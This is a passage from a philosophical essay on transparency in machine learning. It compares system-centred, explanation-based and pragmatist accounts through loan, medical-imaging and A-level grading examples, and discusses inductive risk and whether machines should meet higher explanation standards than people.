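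They also argue that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting unfairness. They say that because past injustice has affected people's wealth, a bank that estimates repayment accurately may end up using race or a proxy for it, so finding race in a model doesn't prove that the procedure is unfair. Even if this is true, the finding is still a good reason to investigate, just as a smoke alarm is a good reason to check for a fire even though people can smell smoke without one and burnt toast can set it off.

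Their argument about trust depends on how well people can judge arguments. If a recommendation is wrong, they say, any argument for it must contain a mistake, and an expert who notices the mistake will reject the recommendation. Lim and colleagues answer with the analogy of a doctor who employs a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Since he can make a convincing case for anything, a patient learns very little from hearing that he has made one.

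Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 recommendations right, and a second program writes an argument for each one. In the first row of the table, the bad arguments are clumsy, and the doctor catches most of them but also rejects a few good ones. In the second row, the program writes better.

| Arguments for wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she rejects | Right ones she rejects | Accepted recommendations that are right |
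|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 15 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| Persuasive | 2 of 20 | none | 80 of 98 (82%) |

Without any arguments, she could have accepted everything and been right 80% of the time. The clumsy program helps her a great deal and the persuasive one hardly at all. Muralidharan and Savulescu admit that a plausible bad argument can mislead people, so they want the first model to be as reliable as possible. They add that we are better at finding mistakes in other people's reasoning than in our own, which is why scientists have peer review. But a reviewer can conclude that a paper is wrong, whereas this program has to produce arguments for whatever the first model outputs.

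A better program could point out the first model's mistakes. Lim and colleagues think such a program would be very valuable, but they wonder why, if it also predicted well, hospitals wouldn't use it to make the recommendations instead. If hospitals did, the reasons it gave could also be the reasons it had acted on, and the same account would explain and justify the decision.

Lim and colleagues also give an example of a benefit that justifiability can't easily provide. Researchers used an AI model to predict outcomes for cardiac arrest patients whose blood was being pumped and oxygenated by a machine outside the body. The model associated the outcome with creatinine, a waste product measured in the blood, and this led to a new score for deciding who should get the treatment. A program that justifies its recommendations using accepted medical knowledge would have had no basis for citing creatinine.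 This refutes the claim that *every* reason for wanting transparency is a reason for wanting justifiability, though the claim may still hold for a patient like Dave, who wants to know what to do and has a doctor to help him.

### Evidence that a system is reliable

Another way to do without transparency is to show that a system works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, asks when a researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output. One answer, which Durán calls justification by transparency, is that someone has to show how the algorithm arrived at the output. Durán proposes an alternative, *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing an output if and only if the system that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true or scientifically valid outputs across an appropriate range of cases.

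Durán compares algorithms with microscopes. A biologist trusts a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, because she has learned to use it, and because other scientists can assess what she reports. He looks for similar *reliability indicators* in algorithms and sorts them into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as how well a program's forecasts of a disease match the records of earlier patients. The second concerns the scientific knowledge experts have built into the system. The third concerns how a scientific community debates the results and checks them against what it already believes.

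Durán illustrates the difference with a study from 2016. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the first result wasn't due to chance. Durán thinks nobody was justified in believing the network's outputs anyway, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with anything researchers know about crime. He adds that transparency would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because justifying an output by citing the same functions that computed it is circular.

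The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who thinks a calculation proves its own result, but people also want to see a calculation to find out what is wrong with it. Suppose the non-criminals in the photographs had mostly worn collars and the criminals hadn't, and the network was relying on the collars. Anyone who learned this would stop believing its outputs, however accurate they had been so far. Durán allows something close to this in a footnote, saying that a defender of post-hoc explanation could argue that the network was ignoring scientifically relevant features.

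Some of his indicators also require knowledge of the system. He compares BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, with an imaginary twin that proposes a drug just by analysing data, with no accepted medical models built in. Durán thinks that researchers have better justification for believing the real system. But to tell which one they are using, they have to know roughly what is inside it. This knowledge is much less than full transparency, since they don't need to trace the system's calculations, but it overlaps with what Creel calls functional transparency.

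Durán could answer that a system's reliability justifies a belief whether or not the believer knows about it, and his definition seems to allow this. A doctor who found a program on a memory stick and followed its advice would then be as justified as a colleague who had studied the tests, as long as the program was reliable. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, and the answer doesn't help a hospital decide which program to buy.

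The phrase "an appropriate range of cases" raises a further difficulty. Suppose a model is right about 960 of 1,000 patients, and all 40 mistakes concern the 50 patients with asthma. It's right 96% of the time overall, but only 20% for asthmatics. A doctor with an asthmatic patient should use the second figure, but she can do so only if someone has thought to separate those patients from the rest. More testing could reveal the problem, as could examining how the model treats asthma. Durán himself stresses that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best diagnoses.

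None of these difficulties shows that belief always requires transparency. People reasonably believe a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works, and a well-tested model may deserve the same confidence. But Durán's theory is about when to believe an output. A bank could have excellent evidence that its network predicts defaults correctly and still not tell an applicant why she was refused or what she could do about it.

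### Reasons that the public can argue about

In *Beyond Transparency*, which shares only its main title with Durán's chapter, Pamuk considers governments and the people they govern, and asks who gains power from each kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation helps someone get what she wants, but it can also increase the state's power over her. If a child protection system tells parents that they can keep their child by moving house, they will probably move, whether or not the advice makes sense to them. Publishing technical details has a different drawback. Most people need experts to interpret them, and these experts often work for the companies that build such systems.

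Pamuk therefore wants officials to give a *system-level justification*. They would have to explain publicly why they chose the system's target, how they trained it to meet that target and how well the training worked, and how the system affects different groups. Citizens could then judge these choices by their own political values, as they would judge a new budget.

One of Pamuk's examples is an algorithm that assigned A-level grades to British students during the Covid-19 pandemic, although it didn't use machine learning. The government had cancelled the exams, and the algorithm predicted grades partly from each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. According to Pamuk, the public could hold officials responsible because the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and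 keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

Neither a counterfactual nor a list of weights would have helped as much. Suppose nobody at a school had ever got the top grade, and the algorithm kept the school's results in line with past years. The school's best student couldn't have got the top grade whatever she did. She could learn from a counterfactual only that she should have gone to a different school. She would want to challenge the decision to preserve past results, which somebody in government made before the algorithm calculated anything.

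Pamuk also discusses a tool that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county has been remarkably open, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. This has let researchers study whether the tool is biased, and they disagree. But Pamuk says county officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

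This is good evidence that publishing information isn't enough for democratic accountability, but it doesn't show that officials' justifications would be enough. If the officials had announced that their tool treated Black and white families equally, without publishing the data, the families would have had to take their word for it. Pamuk accepts that transparency is useful for accountability and objects only to relying on it alone. So the accountability Pamuk cares about requires the government's reasons, in terms that citizens understand, and enough access for someone to check them.

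### Can a concept's value settle its definition?

If we defined transparency by its value, it would mean one thing to the loan officer, who needs to know how the score works, and another to the A-level students, who need to know what the government was trying to do. To a researcher who only wants to know whether to believe an output, it might mean just a good test record. We could avoid this variation by choosing one benefit as the most important and defining transparency as whatever serves it, but people who care more about another benefit would have no reason to accept the definition.

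Even if everyone wanted transparency for the same purpose, that purpose wouldn't determine what transparency is. Sailors once ate lemons to prevent scurvy, and vitamin C tablets prevent it just as well. That is a reason to carry tablets, and perhaps to stop carrying lemons, but the tablets still aren't lemons. Similarly, if tests or justifications give people everything they wanted from transparency, they are substitutes for transparency rather than forms of it.

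Defining transparency by its value would also make some useful questions trivial. Muralidharan and Savulescu claim that transparency doesn't help people challenge decisions, and Lim and colleagues claim that it helps doctors learn. Both claims can be tested against evidence. But if "transparency" meant whatever helps people challenge decisions, the first claim would contradict itself. The word is more useful in these debates if we can say what transparency is before we know whether it does any good.

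Writers who want much the same information disagree about what to call it. Loi and colleagues call it transparency when an organisation publishes its system's goals and how well the system meets them. Pamuk wants governments to explain very similar things, but calls this justification and contrasts it with transparency. They could agree about why citizens need this information and still use the word "transparency" differently.

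What people value has some bearing on definitions, since there's little point in a word for a distinction that makes no difference to anyone. The loan officer's problem is a good reason to have a word for knowledge of how a system works, and the A-level students' problem is a good reason to have one for a government's account of its aims. But neither problem shows which of these we should call "transparency".

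## When is a machine learning system transparent enough?

Defining transparency does not settle how much of it a system needs. A regulator could demand more transparency from a cancer test than from a program that sorts holiday photographs, and still mean the same thing by the word in both cases.

The two questions are easy to confuse because some definitions already contain a standard. Fleisher calls a model transparent to someone only if they can understand it to a sufficient degree, and Hayes and colleagues require information that is sufficient for a purpose. Anyone applying either definition must first decide what is sufficient, whereas Vaassen's definition sets no minimum.

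### Verdicts on the four cases

The accounts are easier to compare if we fix the person and her purpose in each case. In cases A, C and D, she is a rejected loan applicant who wants to check that the bank scored her properly. In case B, she is a user who wants to know why the language model gave her a particular answer.

On a system-centred account, the points score is transparent in both A and D, because anyone with the code and some skill could learn the whole scheme. (Whether they could also reconstruct her refusal depends on whether the bank's computer keeps logs.) The language model in B is opaque, since even engineers who have every parameter can't follow how it reaches an answer. Assuming the network in C is large, it is opaque for the same reason, regardless of the bank's secrecy.

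On an explanation-based account, transparency depends on what the applicant can understand, so the score is opaque to her both in A, where it's secret, and in D, where she can't read the code.

The user in case B can at least reword her question and see how the answer changes. She learns about some of the causes of the answer this way, so the model is slightly transparent to her on Vaassen's account. It is hardly transparent to her on Fleisher's account, where transparency depends on whether she understands the model. In case C, the applicant learns one cause of her refusal from the bank's letter. Fleisher could call the network explainable to her, but not transparent.

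For a pragmatist, whether the system is transparent enough depends on the applicant's purpose. She can't check her score with what she has in A or C, and the user can't answer their question from the published files in B either. Pragmatists disagree about D, where the applicant has the code but can't read it.

| Case | System-centred | Explanation-based | Pragmatist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: secret points score | transparent | opaque | opaque |
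| B: published language model | opaque | opaque, or very slightly transparent | opaque |
| C: secret network with counterfactual letters | opaque | slightly transparent | opaque for checking a score, transparent for learning what pay rise would have been enough |
| D: points score published as code | transparent | opaque | opaque for Hayes and colleagues, arguably transparent for Brännström and colleagues |

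If we replace the applicant and the user with an expert who has full access and wants to know how each system reaches its results, then on all three accounts the points score is transparent in A and D, and the models in B and C remain largely opaque. So the accounts differ on A and D only because they differ on whether the applicant's position counts. All three would support the bank publishing the scheme in plain words. They would differ on whether this made the score transparent or told people about a score that was already transparent.

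The disagreement about case C is more substantial because it leads to different advice for the bank. Suppose the bank improves its letters until every applicant receives 20 true counterfactuals, covering everything on the application form. On Vaassen's account, this makes the network much more transparent to the applicants. On a system-centred account, it's almost as opaque as before, because the letters reveal little about how it computes its results. Someone who follows Vaassen could tell the bank that good letters are enough, while a defender of a system-centred account would want someone to study the network or replace it. The difference could show up if the bank changed its form, as with the two loan models that agreed on every application.

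### Which facts, and how certain

A standard of transparency has to specify which facts people need. Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency (knowledge of the algorithm, of the code and of the run) and concludes that fully removing a system's opacity takes all three, but that one can be enough for a particular goal. A doctor who wonders whether a diagnostic program has learned something silly may need only a short list of the factors that influenced a diagnosis. If the list shows toe injuries as an important sign of short-sightedness, something has probably gone wrong. The list would be much less useful to the engineers who maintain the program, because they need to follow the steps it takes.

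A standard also has to specify how sure people must be of those facts. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that this depends partly on what happens if they are wrong. Scientists always risk accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, which philosophers call *inductive risk*. Some philosophers argue that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm outside science.

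Sullivan gives no formula, but a simple one shows the idea. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, c the cost of accepting it if it's false, and r the cost of rejecting it if it's true. Accepting the hypothesis has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)c < pr, which is the same as p > c/(c + r)

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, it makes sense to accept it whenever it is more likely than not. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, its probability has to be above 99%.

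### One network in an archive and a clinic

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that sorts old photographs of skin into two folders for its students, one for melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and one for harmless moles. A researcher wants to know which features the network uses to classify the photographs. She makes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, and they mostly highlight uneven colouring. But many of the melanoma photographs also show a ruler that a doctor placed beside the mark, and the network could have learned to use the ruler instead. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it uses colouring.

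If she is wrong, a few photographs may end up in the wrong folder. If wrongly accepting the hypothesis about colouring would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, and she can accept it.

The hospital then decides to use the same network to screen patients. The researcher is still asking which features the network relies on. But if it relies on rulers, it may miss cancers in photographs without them. If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is now 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she needs to be more than 99% sure to accept it, and she is only 90% sure.

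So she covers the rulers in a set of melanoma photographs and runs the network again. Suppose the results have a 95% chance of staying the same if the network goes by colouring, and a 5% chance if it goes by rulers. They do stay the same, which is 19 times as likely if the network goes by colouring. The odds in favour of colouring therefore rise from 9:1 to 171:1, a probability of about 99.4%, which is enough for the clinic.

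Sullivan calls the researcher's question the *internal* problem of opacity, which is whether claims about how a model works are faithful to the model. The *external* problem is whether the features the model responds to are really connected with what it's supposed to detect. Doctors already have a lot of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with melanoma. Even so, one real melanoma network was accurate only on light skin, because of its training data. A defender of a system-centred account would probably count only the internal problem as a lack of transparency, since evidence about skin cancer isn't knowledge of how the network works.

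Both problems are harder in Sullivan's other main example, a network that Wang and Kosinski trained to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They took its success as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. The supposed link between orientation and the shape of the face is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. So Sullivan thinks researchers need more evidence before accepting this theory than they would for a less dangerous one, and need to know in more detail how the network classifies people. A much rougher check would be enough for a network that reads handwritten numbers. The researchers' saliency maps showed that the network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, which casts doubt on the claim about facial shape.

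The argument is about when to accept that a model explains something. Sullivan sets aside when to use a model, and even allows that some high-stakes uses might need less transparency. The hospital in the example could test its network on thousands of patients photographed without rulers and not care what the network looks at. It would still need to know what the network looks at to teach doctors what it had noticed, or to predict where it would fail.

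The hospital's values affect the researcher's work even if, as a sceptic could propose, she just reports her 90% and lets the hospital decide whether that is enough. Her calculation would not depend on those values, but she would still have to choose which method to use and when to stop checking. Sullivan argues that when the inductive risk is high, researchers should use a more reliable method for interpreting a model even if it needs much more computing power.

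### Keeping the pass mark out of the definition

A system-centred account is compatible with all of this. The network has the same parameters in the archive and the clinic, and people could find out the same things about it in both places, but how much the hospital should find out before relying on it depends on where it is used. Sullivan seems to need this distinction too, since she says that the melanoma and sexual-orientation networks are about equally opaque even though we can learn much more about the world from the melanoma network.

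However, she also says that transparency is relative to stakeholders, because someone has to choose which aspects of a model to reveal in a form that people can understand. A defender of a system-centred account can reply that this choice determines which facts we look for, but not which facts we could find. But the comparison with a suitcase fails here, because weight is a single quantity, whereas one model may have a training history that is easy to reconstruct and a rule that nobody can state, and another may be the reverse. We can't say which is more transparent *overall* without deciding which facts matter more. So on a system-centred account, we can describe a model without making practical judgements, but we probably can't make every comparison between models without them.

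Including the threshold for "transparent enough" in the definition of transparency has an odd result. Suppose that a "sufficient degree" of understanding, in Fleisher's definition, depends on how serious an error would be. The network could then be transparent to the researcher while it sorts the archive and stop being transparent to her when the hospital announces the screening programme, although she understands it exactly as well as before. This is not contradictory, since a suitcase can also become too heavy when its owner changes airlines, even though its weight stays the same.

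### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

If only the harm from errors mattered, a neural network and a human loan officer who make the same decisions would need to be equally transparent. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people expect more of the network. One of their examples is a report in which a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

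People often can't accurately explain their own choices. In an experiment by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Zerilli and colleagues point out that courts only partly avoid such problems, because a judge may not know what has influenced her, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness is credible.

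They propose that machines should give explanations like the ones we accept from people. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. We usually accept the last kind from people, as when a loan officer says she refused an application because she thought the applicant would miss payments. Similarly, an insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. By this standard, the letters in case C might well be good enough.

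They think transparency standards should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They also think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Others defend a common standard for different reasons. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that public authorities should explain decisions made with AI the same way they explain any other decision, because the authority then remains fully responsible for the decision however it was made. The Psychologist reports on a team who think it may harm society to demand more transparency from inscrutable algorithms than from less accurate people. The magazine adds that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate at the task.

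### Replies to the argument for one standard

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires sometimes leave out what we most need to know. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A program that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. Saying that the program "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down wouldn't tell anyone that one faulty sensor was enough to bring the aircraft down, which engineers have to know to prevent another crash.

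Explanations by design can matter for people too. If someone shouts insults because of a neurological disorder, we explain the shouting by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh think the difference between people and programs is that we know much more about how programs work than about how brains do, and can change programs more easily, which makes us more responsible for what programs do. They also use Zerilli and colleagues' concession that there is always some reason to make a decision as transparent as possible if the drawbacks aren't too great. If we can make a program more transparent than a person without unreasonable drawbacks, we should.

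Their other argument concerns what they call *proper black boxes*. Imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures by combining the colours of individual pixels x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody knows what "belief" about dogs this corresponds to, so nobody can give the kind of explanation we accept from people. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to explain such a network by its design. It's doubtful that this is a *higher* standard, though. If the bank gave an applicant the formula and the layout of the network, she would have more information than a loan officer could give her about his own brain, but no reason for the refusal that she could understand.

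Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Hill argues that we can tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same in everyone and we have long experience of them. The processes in AI systems vary with the data and the goals, and they change quickly. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, Hill says, whereas a machine might discriminate in new ways, and its plausible reasons might conceal this. On this view, a bank couldn't defend an opaque lending system by pointing out that its loan officers can't account for all their decisions either. But if the problem is that we don't know what a machine will do in unusual cases, testing it on many of them could reduce the need for transparency, at least where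 testers can think of the right ones.

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists can trust AI-based research without full transparency, because even scientists working without AI draw conclusions that might turn out to be wrong. But in earlier work he rejected the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give a reason for a decision, they commit themselves to it, and others criticise them if they don't act accordingly. Suppose a loan officer says she refused an applicant because he had spent only a year in his job. If she approves a similar applicant the next day who has spent only six months in his, her colleagues will want to know why. So she has an incentive to follow her stated reason in later decisions.

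There is some evidence that this happens. In follow-ups to the experiment with the faces, participants who had explained a choice they never made later did choose that face. A separate program that explains a network's decisions has no such effect on the network. If its explanation cites age when the network actually used ethnicity, the explanation will stay false until a programmer notices.

This gives a reason to trust people's explanations as predictions, but it's less useful to the first applicant. If the officer actually refused him because she disliked his clothes, her later consistency doesn't make her explanation true. The contrast may also be weaker for a language model that writes out its reasons, since it can reread them later in the same conversation and they may influence what it writes next.

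Whether people and machines are equally opaque also depends on what opacity is. Researchers can read every parameter of a network, run it again with one item changed, and keep a complete record of what it did. They can't do any of this with a loan officer's brain, so on a system-centred account the officer is probably more opaque. On an explanation-based account she may be more transparent, because she can answer questions in words that an applicant understands. But her answers make her more transparent only if they are correct, and the experiment with the faces puts that in doubt.

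### What to check

An auditor would test the network in case C differently under each position. On a system-centred account, she would give experts full access and ask them to state the rule the network applies, show how the code carries it out, and reconstruct a single refusal from the logs. On an explanation-based account, she would give applicants their letters and then ask them to predict the result of a slightly different application. On a pragmatist account, she would list the groups involved and check whether each can get and use the information it needs.

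Sullivan's argument adds a first step, which is to estimate how much harm a false belief about the network could do. The greater the harm, the more thoroughly the auditor should check the explanations. Sullivan mentions two known faults in explanations. Saliency maps can look the same for different outputs, in which case they don't show why the model chose one output over another, and programs that search for counterfactuals can produce statements that contradict each other.

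Following Zerilli and colleagues, the auditor would compare the bank's letters with what a good loan officer would have told the same applicants. When the stakes are high, she would also review the network's results regularly, since Zerilli and colleagues don't think a certificate obtained before the bank bought the system is enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh would have her read the design documents to find out whether a single wrong item in the data could cause a refusal. Hill's worry gives her a reason to try strange applications as well as typical ones, and the argument about commitment gives her a reason to check whether the reasons in this month's letters correctly predict next month's decisions.

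A developer who chooses an explanation program also has to check whether its inaccuracies deceive people. Fleisher defended such programs by comparing their inaccuracies to the useful simplifications in scientific models. *SIDEs* (2024) offers a framework for telling whether a program's inaccuracies are like those simplifications or are merely deceptive. It finds that leading methods for ranking the importance of inputs fail this test, as do counterfactual explanations, though it suggests remedies. The bank in case C sends out only counterfactuals. Even if all of them are true, its developers would have to check what applicants wrongly conclude from them, such as that only income counted.
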